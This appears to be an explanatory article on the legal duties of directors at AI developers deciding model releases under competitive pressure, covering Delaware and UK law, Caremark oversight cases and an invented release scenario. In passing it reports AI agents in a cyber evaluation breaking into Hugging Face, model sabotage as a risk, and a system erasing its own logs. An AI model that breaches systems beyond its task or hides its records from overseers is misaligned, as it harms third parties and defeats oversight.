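# Directors' duties at AI developers when rivals are racing to release

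## Boards, release decisions and the duties directors owe

Directors' duties are the obligations that corporate law places on members of a company's board. They are the same for a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) as for any other company. They are unusually important in AI because a handful of companies build the most capable models and compete to release them first, while some of them describe the technology as dangerous. According to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has warned that AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people.

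Commercial pressure on these boards grew during 2026. SpaceX, which owns an AI business, sold shares to the public in June, and Anthropic followed in November with a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. The board ultimately holds that authority in law, even where managers use it day to day.

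### Stockholders, directors, officers and the charter

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its owners and the people who work for it. Its owners are the stockholders, who hold shares and usually have votes. They do not run the business but elect directors, who together form the board. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the company's business under the board's management or direction. The word "direction" allows directors to leave daily work to officers, who are the chief executive, the finance chief and other senior managers. The board appoints the officers and can dismiss them.

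One person can hold several of these positions. When SpaceX listed, Elon Musk was to be its chief executive, technology chief, board chairman and dominant stockholder, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

The charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state. It sets the classes of stock, the votes each class carries and any purpose beyond profit. With minor exceptions, the board can amend it only by proposing a change and putting it to a stockholder vote. A charter can separate economic rights from voting power almost completely. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its public investors hold Class A stock with one vote a share, its strategic business partners mostly hold Class N stock with no general vote, and two other classes carry great voting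 power but no economic rights.

Those who elect a company's directors still have to act through them. An independent trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, but it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only elect and remove directors, who have that power. Directors who use it may lack the support to make their decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Altman returned without anyone needing to show that the board had lacked the legal authority to dismiss him.

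### Why the state of incorporation matters

An American company may incorporate in a state where it has no offices. Anthropic, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company, its directors, its officers and its stockholders. The US Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that a company could otherwise face conflicting demands from several states. A California judge hearing a claim that Anthropic's directors had breached their duties would therefore apply Delaware law to those duties. The doctrine covers only internal relations, so a Delaware company must still follow the safety, employment and consumer laws of the places where it operates.

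The state where a company is incorporated affects which stockholders can sue. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law allows a company to block suits by stockholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock. By contrast, stockholders in Google and Facebook could sue in Delaware's courts when those companies went public, as Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* notes. Companies can also change states. Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas after a stockholder with nine shares won a Delaware ruling that cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package. An appeal court later restored the package.

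OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people affected and a stated public benefit. *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that OpenAI took that form in 2025 and remains under a nonprofit's control. That reorganisation gave the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation has its own board, which is why Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, wrote of two bankers joining OpenAI's "boards".

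At Anthropic, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote for the other three, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable outside body. Their stockholders elect the board, and founders hold much of the vote. Meta's chief executive has a majority of the votes (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*). Musk combined SpaceX with his AI company, xAI, in 2026. SpaceX's insiders hold shares with ten votes each, while public shares carry one (CNA, *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*).

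| Developer | Corporate form | Place of incorporation | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control; not listed | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; listed November 2026 | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; stockholders elect three, with 50.1% of that vote in the founders' hands |
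| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Ordinary listed corporation | Delaware (Google, at its 2004 listing) | Stockholders; the founders received supervoting shares |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Delaware (at its 2012 listing) | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary listed corporation; listed June 2026 | Texas | Stockholders; Musk held over 82% of the votes at listing |

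### What directors owe

The duty of care requires a director to inform herself and deliberate before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires her to act for the company and its stockholders, not for herself or anyone else. Good faith means honestly pursuing the company's interests within the law, and Delaware courts treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. Independent judgment means deciding on the merits, free of personal interest and another person's control.

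A board acts by vote, but each director owes these duties personally, so two directors who vote the same way can be in different legal positions if one had a private stake in the result. Officers owe the same duties, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009). A chief executive who withholds a test result from the board therefore risks personal liability, whatever the directors did.

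Delaware's judges developed directors' duties largely case by case. In the United Kingdom, Parliament set out the general duties in sections 171 to 177 of the Companies Act 2006, including separate duties to exercise independent judgment and to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. In both places, a director can meet every duty and still approve a release that goes badly wrong.

### How a release decision is made

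A release decision is a decision to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or for use inside the company. It usually begins with capability tests. Staff and outside testers check, for instance, whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon, or could replace the developer's own researchers. They then compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before use or release. Anthropic published the first such framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these frameworks. Management weighs the test results against the commercial plan and recommends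 a release date, which someone with authority approves.

Who that somebody is depends largely on the company. Delaware's statute requires a board vote for certain acts, such as a merger, but the launch of a product is not among them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, gives an unusually full account of one developer's procedure:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers the company's public models and some internal ones. Colleagues then look for gaps in its method and evidence.
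2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of the policy, approve the report. They make the final determination on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for deployment that follow from it.
3. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

Ordinarily, Anthropic's directors learn of a decision after two members of management have made it. Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model, but the company commits to publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

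The policy's one exception concerns competition. A developer may concede that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk but still argue for going ahead because rivals' models impose much of that risk anyway. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. When it plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy also provides for outside reviewers in some cases. They may receive the report up to a week after the directors do and have 30 days to comment, so their views can arrive after the board has voted. Anthropic says it will work toward completing the outside review before the board votes.

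Directors also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, so they set the rules that management applies. They receive quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

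OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power lets directors intervene before a launch, provided management gives them enough information in time.

### Use inside the company

A model can do damage before any customer sees it. The serious incidents of 2026 arose in training and testing. In July, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A board that considered only launch dates would have had no occasion to discuss this risk.

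Anthropic's policy covers some internal use. Its Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either of sabotage by the model or from automated research. At a minimum, this includes any model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The timing is looser than for a public launch. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use meets this description, and in the next Risk Report it reviews whether the decision was reasonable. Critics consider the protection thin. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's objection that a second framework, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Internal use is also hard for directors to oversee because it seldom has a launch day. Engineers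 may give a model more tasks and wider access week by week, and the board may never discuss any of these steps unless it has asked for reports on them.

### An invented case: ten days or eight weeks

A hypothetical Delaware developer has revenue of $65 billion a year. A rival will launch a competing model in ten days. The developer's new model is ready to ship, but its safety team wants eight more weeks of tests. The chief executive asks the board to approve a release in ten days.

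The company's size is realistic. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The Tech Portal reports that the same accounts show $69.8 billion of purchases and leases falling due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, although Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. A company in that position would survive a two-month delay, but those obligations would give its board strong reasons not to want one.

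If the tests start at once and run to time, the developer will release 46 days later than the chief executive proposes. At $65 billion a year, its total revenue over those 46 days is about $8.2 billion. The immediate loss from the delay would be smaller, because customers would keep paying for existing models, and the developer would lose sales only from those who left for the rival or held back new orders. Some of those customers might never return, so the losses could continue beyond the 46 days. The board has to estimate the total loss, although nobody can do so with confidence, and the chief executive, who has given an estimate, wants the earlier date.

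The chief executive could argue that the company will lose customers if it waits, or that the rival's model will expose the public to the same dangers anyway, so waiting protects nobody. Under a policy like Anthropic's, only the second argument would require management to get the board's approval. In this hypothetical case, the chief executive has brought the matter to the directors himself, so they must deal with it whichever argument he uses.

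The directors have more than two options. They could allow a release to a small group of customers while testing continues, or ask the safety team which tests matter most and whether any could finish within ten days. They could also refuse to set a date until they have heard from the safety team without the chief executive in the room. They cannot have the full results of eight weeks of testing by the tenth day, so a director who votes for the early date has to decide how much she needs to know about what is missing.

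## Care: being properly informed before approving a release

Under the duty of care, a director must inform herself of "all material information reasonably available" to her before voting, and examine it critically, but she need not wait until she knows everything. The Delaware Supreme Court applied that test in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), still the leading case on boards that decide too hastily.

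The directors of the invented developer can get much of this information by asking which tests the safety team has finished, what those tests showed, what the extra eight weeks would cover and why the team wants them. The results of the unfinished tests are harder to classify, because the board can get them only by letting the rival launch first. Delaware's judges give directors considerable discretion over how much information to gather. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, quote a 1989 ruling on the sale of the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, in which the judge called the amount of information to gather before a decision "itself a business judgment". They add that courts still review that choice more closely than the decision that follows it. A board may therefore approve a release without the missing results, but it has to know that they are missing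 and have some idea of what they might show.

### What directors should do and what courts will punish

Lawyers separate the standard of conduct, which describes how directors should behave, from the standard of review, which a judge uses to decide whether to intervene. The duty of care calls for directors to act with reasonable diligence, but according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, judges step in only for gross negligence, when directors have "drastically departed" from what would be expected of a careful person in that position. A director can therefore fall well short of the standard of conduct and still win in court.

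The gap exists because stockholders generally want directors to take sensible risks, and directors would take fewer of them if they had to pay personally whenever one failed.

Courts apply this restraint through the business judgment rule. A judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, that a majority of them had a conflict of interest, or that they acted in bad faith. Without such proof, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. A disastrous release does not by itself rebut the presumption. The rule also covers an informed decision to wait eight weeks, provided the board is serving the right interests.

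If the plaintiff rebuts the presumption, the directors have to justify the decision. This rarely happens in cases about care alone, which is why lawyers still discuss the 1980 sale of a railcar company.

### The sale of Trans Union

Trans Union earned most of its money by leasing railcars. Its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was nearing compulsory retirement at 65 when he worked out a possible sale price of $55 a share, or $690 million in all. He based the price on how much debt a buyer could repay from the company's cash flow, and did not estimate what the company was worth. He proposed it to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker accepted within days and demanded the board's answer by the evening of Sunday 21 September.

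That Friday, Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day and told almost nobody why. An hour before it met, he presented the offer to his senior managers, and nearly all of them opposed it. Donald Romans, the finance chief, thought the price was too low.

The board met for about two hours, and Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary of the terms and no valuation of the company. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study, and Van Gorkom had not read it himself. He did not tell the directors that he had proposed the price. Romans told them that $55 was at the bottom of the range of fair prices, but he had studied what a buyer could finance and made clear that his study was not a valuation. Van Gorkom had not invited the company's investment bankers. The directors approved the sale, and he signed the agreement that evening at a party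 for the opening of Chicago's opera season.

The $55 price was about 45% above the $38 at which the shares were trading, and holders of 69.9% of the stock later voted for the deal. The trial judge found for the directors, partly because they had considered the sale on three occasions over four months. The Supreme Court reversed his decision by three votes to two. Justice Horsey, writing for the majority in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, held that the directors had been grossly negligent and must pay the plaintiffs any amount by which the fair value of their shares exceeded $55. The total price of $690 million implies about 12.5 million shares, so each dollar of difference could have cost the directors up to $12.5 million. The defendants settled for $23.5 million.

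Nobody had accused these directors of dishonesty. Four of the five outside directors were chief executives, and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school, but the court did not accept their experience as a substitute for information about the deal. A board of AI researchers would have the same problem if it approved a release without seeing the model's test results.

Pritzker's deadline did not help the directors' case either. The majority said the directors had faced no crisis or emergency, and treated the time pressure as one reason they should have asked more questions. A rival's launch is a more genuine constraint than a buyer's ultimatum because the board cannot negotiate an extension. A judge might well accept it as a reason for not waiting eight weeks, but it would be a poor reason for not reading results that the safety team already has, since ten days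 is plenty of time to read them.

The court also judged the vote only on the information available that Saturday, not on what the directors learned afterwards. If the developer releases on the tenth day and finishes its tests in the eighth week, the test results, good or bad, will not prove whether the board was properly informed when it voted.

The Trans Union directors also made the mistake of measuring the offer against a market price they believed was too low. Directors can make the same mistake when approving a release if they rely on an earlier model's harmless record. That record is weak evidence of a new model's safety if staff have warned the board that the new model can do things the old one could not.

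### Relying on managers and experts

Directors cannot test a frontier model themselves, but Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. She may also rely on outsiders if the company chose them with reasonable care and she reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise. A safety team's report qualifies, and so does an evaluation by a competent outside laboratory.

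In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Trans Union directors claimed this protection and lost. The court was willing to treat an officer's informal investigation as a report, but Van Gorkom had not read the agreement he described, and Romans was answering a different question from the one before the board. The court wrote that directors were entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance". A few reasonable questions to either man would have shown the directors how little information they had.

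If the chief executive gives the board a report that finds no serious danger, but the directors know that management cut the tests short, they can rely on the report only for the tests that the team completed. In a May 2026 lecture, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discussed a similar limit under Australian law. He quoted a ruling that directors may trust management without checking unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, "facts that would deny reliance" (Bell 2026, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). A safety team's request for eight more weeks looks like such a fact. The directors should ask who stopped the tests and why, preferably with the team in the room.

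But directors who rely on the report in good faith keep their protection if managers conceal the gap and there are no signs of it.

Open disagreement between the chief executive and the safety team is more awkward, because section 141(e) covers reliance on either. The directors may side with the chief executive, but they need some reason to trust his judgment on the subject in dispute. He may know better than anyone how many customers the company would lose in eight weeks, but that is no reason to prefer his opinion on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

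### Whether directors must use AI to inform themselves

How much a board can reasonably find out depends on its tools, and Helleringer and Möslein argue that AI is increasing that amount. Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they are not reasonably informed. AI can analyse far more data than people can, and as AI tools become cheaper and more accurate, a board that ignores them will find it harder to explain why. Helleringer and Möslein expect the duty of care to develop into an "AI judgment rule", which would require some use of AI. In their view, directors may still weigh the cost of more information against its value, so they need not exhaust every source.

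The argument is especially strong for an AI developer, which could hardly claim that the tools were unfamiliar or too expensive. Its board might ask whether automated testing could do part of the safety team's planned eight weeks of work in ten days. It might also have a model search the raw test records for failures that management left out of its summary.

No court has adopted the rule, however, and Helleringer and Möslein themselves present it as a "foreseeable evolution" of the law. Bell was wary of stronger versions, such as some academics' proposal that boards consult the whole "universe" of digital information. He thought this "may well be too prescriptive" for directors, who must often decide under time pressure, and preferred that they ask whether their information is sufficient and reliable. He also doubted that a director who simply adopted an AI system's recommendation could use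 the business judgment defence in Australia's companies legislation, because she must form a rational belief of her own.

Helleringer and Möslein acknowledge that statistical methods work best on well-defined problems with plenty of relevant data, and do worse as uncertainty grows. The abilities that worry a safety team most may be ones no earlier model had. For now, a plaintiff could cite a board's failure to use an obvious and inexpensive tool as one sign of carelessness, but that failure alone would be unlikely to amount to gross negligence.

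### Why a breach of care rarely costs directors money

The Trans Union ruling alarmed directors at a time when liability insurance was already becoming scarce and expensive. Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7) of the General Corporation Law, which lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter. The clause frees directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for breaching the duty of care. It does not cover anything done before it took effect. Nearly all large Delaware companies now have one.

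The statute sets limits that a charter cannot remove. Directors remain liable for:

- breaches of the duty of loyalty;
- acts that are not in good faith, or that involve intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law;
- unlawful dividends and share purchases;
- transactions that bring them an improper personal benefit.

Exculpation also gives plaintiffs a strong incentive to describe a careless decision as a disloyal one. In *In re Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge should dismiss at the outset a damages claim against a protected director unless the plaintiff alleges facts that support a claim outside the exculpation clause. Showing how careless the decision was is not enough, because the same court had held in *In re Walt Disney* (2006) that gross negligence alone is not bad faith. Plaintiffs can instead allege a breach of the oversight duty,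 which is part of the duty to act in good faith.

In 2022 the legislature extended exculpation to senior officers. A charter can protect them against claims that stockholders bring for their own losses, but not against claims by the company or derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. A bad release usually harms stockholders by harming the company, so they would normally have to sue derivatively. A chief executive who also sits on the board has a director's protection for his vote, but could still have to pay damages for gross negligence in preparing the release as an officer.

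The clause applies only to damages, so a court can still issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. A stockholder who wanted to block the hypothetical release would have ten days to learn of the vote, file a claim and persuade a judge. After the release, a judge could order the company to withdraw the model, but could not undo what people had already done with it.

### The stricter test in the United Kingdom

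Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person. Every director must meet the standard reasonably expected of someone in her role at that company. If she has greater knowledge, skill or experience, she must also meet the standard expected of someone who has it. A former machine-learning researcher could therefore breach the duty by missing a flaw in a test report that a banker on the same board might reasonably overlook.

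A banker on the board would still need to know something about AI. The law firm WilmerHale, which advises boards, says that section 174 does not demand technical expertise but does call for a working understanding of the company's important uses of AI and their risks. At a company whose main product is an AI model, a director who could not follow the summary of a safety report would struggle to meet that standard. WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* also says that AI has created no new duties for UK directors, only changed the circumstances in which they carry out their existing ones.

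In the UK, unlike in Delaware, ordinary negligence is enough for a breach. Section 232 of the Act also voids any provision that exempts directors from liability for negligence towards the company, so a UK developer could not copy Delaware's exculpation clause.

UK directors have other protections. Shareholders can ratify a negligent decision, a court can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, and the company can buy insurance for the board. British judges are also reluctant to substitute their own commercial views for those of directors, although no statute requires them to presume that a board was properly informed. Helleringer and Möslein note that much of UK directors' protection in practice comes from procedural and evidentiary obstacles to a claim.

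### Two records of the same vote

Suppose the developer's directors approve the release in ten days, and the company's charter contains an exculpation clause. The model then fails in a way that the unfinished tests would have caught, and the company loses $3 billion in compensation and cancelled contracts. A stockholder's lawyers obtain the minutes. The State of Delaware lists four things its courts generally consider in such cases, and the two possible records below differ on all four.

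| What the court considers | Oral briefing | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day's notice; the chief executive speaks for twenty minutes and the board votes | Papers arrive three days ahead; the board meets for an afternoon |
| Information | No papers; the chief executive says that testing has gone well and the safety team would like longer | A report lists finished and unfinished tests; a second paper estimates the sales that a delay would cost |
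| Critical review | Nobody asks what remains untested | Directors ask which missing tests matter most and whether any could finish in time |
| Expert advice | Nobody from the safety team attends | The head of safety attends and submits a written dissent that recommends waiting |

The directors probably breached their duty of care by approving the release on the basis of the oral briefing. They knew that the safety team wanted more time and did not ask why, although someone in the building could have told them. Their best argument is that the Trans Union board was selling the whole company, whereas a product launch needs no board vote, so a judge might expect less preparation for it. That argument is weaker if the developer has itself warned of catastrophic risks from its models.

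Even so, the directors would probably pay nothing. The charter excuses them from damages for gross negligence, so a plaintiff would need evidence of disloyalty or bad faith. The chief executive is more exposed. If he was grossly negligent in preparing a briefing that left out the reasons for the team's request, he could be liable as an officer in a derivative suit. If he left them out deliberately, he may have breached the duty of loyalty.

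If the directors had the written report, there is very likely no breach to excuse. The head of safety's dissent helps them, because it shows that they had the case for waiting in front of them when they voted. Directors may reject advice they have understood. The documents would not protect them if the evidence showed that nobody had read them, but the questions recorded in the minutes suggest that the directors had.

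In the UK, the company could try to recover its $3 billion from the directors who relied on the oral briefing, although it would collect only what they and their insurers could pay. The directors would have a much better defence if they had relied on the written report, but a judge would still ask directly whether reasonably diligent directors who had read the dissent could have released the model.

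The dissent could also hurt Delaware directors on a different claim, because it proves what they knew. If the head of safety had written that releasing without the missing tests would break a safety law, and the directors had voted for the early date anyway, a plaintiff could accuse them of knowingly violating the law, which the exculpation clause would not cover.

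## Good faith: setting up safety reporting and acting on warnings

An exculpation clause protects directors who were careless, but not directors who acted in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court explained what bad faith means in *In re Walt Disney* (2006). Disney had hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood agent, as its president and dismissed him about fourteen months later with a severance package worth roughly $130 million. Stockholders accused the directors of approving his contract with hardly any thought. The directors won after a trial because, although they had fallen well short of best practice, they had honestly tried to serve the company. The court gave three examples of bad faith:

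- acting intentionally for a purpose other than the company's best interests;
- acting with the intent to violate positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations;
- intentionally failing to act despite knowing of a duty to act.

Each example depends on what the director intended or knew, so a bad result does not prove any of them.

Backer (2006), in *Disneyovitz Delaware Supreme Court*, read the Delaware Supreme Court's Disney ruling as outlining a separate duty of good faith. Five months later, the same court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, not a separate duty (Delaware Litigation, *Delaware Supreme Court on Good Faith Not a Stand Alone Fiduciary Duty*, 2006). A director who knows she must act and consciously does nothing is therefore disloyal, even if she gains nothing by it.

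Exculpation does not cover a director who knowingly neglects her duties. The legislature wanted to protect honest directors who take risks for the company, and she is not taking that kind of risk.

### The oversight duty

After a disaster, stockholders rarely have evidence that directors meant to harm the company, so they usually allege a breach of the oversight duty, which Chancellor William Allen described in *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve claims that it illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them, and that a sustained or systematic failure to try could make them liable.

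*Stone v. Ritter* turned the *Caremark* opinion into a test that a stockholder can meet in either of two ways. A no-system claim alleges that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, a phrase quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*. A red-flag claim alleges that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or act on its warnings. A red flag is a warning that reaches the board and shows that the company is breaking the law or that a critical safeguard is failing. For either claim, the stockholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, according to Compliance Week.

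In *Stone v. Ritter*, stockholders sued fifteen current and former directors of AmSouth, a bank that paid some $50 million in fines and penalties over alleged breaches of money-laundering rules, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Stone et al. v. Ritter et al* (2006). The claim failed because the board had set up a compliance programme and received reports on it, and no red flag had reached the directors. Employees' failure to report suspicious transactions did not make the directors disloyal.

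Oversight claims almost never reach trial. Judges decide most of them on a motion to dismiss, assuming that the stockholder's specific allegations are true. The rulings against the boards of Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing therefore rest on allegations, many of them drawn from the companies' own records.

### Boards with no safety reporting

Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream and little else, so unsafe food threatened its whole business. In 2015 a listeria outbreak killed three customers. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants for months and needed rescue financing that heavily diluted its existing owners, according to Mondaq. Managers had earlier received test reports of listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*.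 JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* reports that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it.

Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had followed Food and Drug Administration rules. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court replied that nominal compliance with regulations did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. Directors have great freedom to design that system, but they have to try to set one up. A court would give the same answer to an AI developer's board that relied only on managers having filed the right documents with a state agency.

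The case went to trial in February 2026, the first oversight claim to do so. Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive of the time stopped further testing and sent the ice cream out for sale (Kay's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). But Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, said that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes (Kay's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*). After the trial ended in March, a victory for the directors was still highly probable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), although the testimony had raised doubts in court about the company's reporting system.

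The allegations about the board of Boeing, a far larger company, were similar. A Boeing 737 Max operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Stockholders alleged that before the first crash no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and managers decided when to raise it. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn held that these allegations supported a no-system claim, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021).

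Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, had depended on complying with FDA rules, but its directors had let management decide whether to tell them about compliance problems. In September 2025, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company disputes, held that this did not meet even the baseline requirement, according to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* notes that the claim came from an administrator who had taken over the company's rights in the bankruptcy, which made it easier to plead than a stockholder's derivative suit. Still, the ruling is a concern for any developer whose directors hear about failed safety tests only when the chief executive mentions them.

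### Boards that ignored warnings

In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) the Court of Chancery allowed a red-flag claim against the company's directors to proceed. Clovis had no drug on the market and was relying on a treatment it was developing for lung cancer. Under its clinical trial's rules, a patient counted as responding only if a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Managers also counted unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look more effective. The directors, several of whom had long experience in the industry, allegedly understood the rule and received reports showing that managers were breaking it, but did nothing while the company published the inflated results.

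Clovis is the closest of the older cases to the release of an AI model. An AI developer also tests its product under a written protocol, and its board may include scientists who can tell when a summary leaves something out. A Clovis-type claim would be strongest if those directors saw that managers were reporting a safety test as passed when it had not met the agreed conditions, and if a binding rule required the company to report the result accurately.

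Boeing's directors also faced a red-flag claim covering the months between the two crashes. The complaint alleged that after the Lion Air accident, they accepted management's assurances and treated the crash largely as a public-relations problem, without investigating for themselves whether the aircraft was safe. Zurn let this claim proceed too. She also treated false public statements about how closely the board had monitored the aircraft as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

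A second Boeing case shows how much harder the claim becomes once a board has a working system. After the crashes, the board set up an aerospace safety committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 in flight because workers had removed its bolts during repairs and not put them back. Stockholders sued again. Their complaint devoted 95 pages to reports that the board and its committees had received over three years about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026.

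The judge held that a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, according to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. Reports of general operating problems that managers were already investigating were at most "yellow flags". Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, say that she also rejected the idea that the volume of reporting alone could count against the board. Their firm represented Boeing, so they had a reason to stress that part of the opinion, but it addresses a common worry among directors that asking for more safety reports will create more evidence of what they knew. It will, but the requests are also evidence that the board was trying to oversee safety, and after the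 2026 ruling a judge is likely to give that considerable weight if the directors responded to what they read.

Red-flag claims can still survive a motion to dismiss. In 2026 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, an estate agency, had failed to respond to clear warnings of sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026).

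At an AI developer, warnings may come from an AI system that decides which test results or security alerts a person should see. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this does not change the legal standard, because a board cannot consciously ignore a warning it never received. But he thinks directors could be acting in bad faith if they keep relying on the system after noticing signs that it is failing, such as fewer alerts each month while staff complaints increase. They would need only to ask who had checked the model and when, not to understand how it works.

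### What officers must pass on

Directors depend on officers for most of what they learn. In *In re McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers owe their own duty of oversight within the areas they run. They must make a good-faith effort to collect information about those areas and must report red flags upward. The claim was against the company's former head of personnel, who had allegedly ignored sexual harassment there and taken part in it. The court later dismissed the case because the board had tried to deal with the workplace culture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

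A developer's chief technology officer or head of safety could owe this duty with respect to testing, if the post carries an officer's authority. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay on oversight of self-improving AI, gives the example of an internal report that a system has begun erasing its own logs. An officer who read that report and did not escalate it would risk liability even if the board never heard about it.

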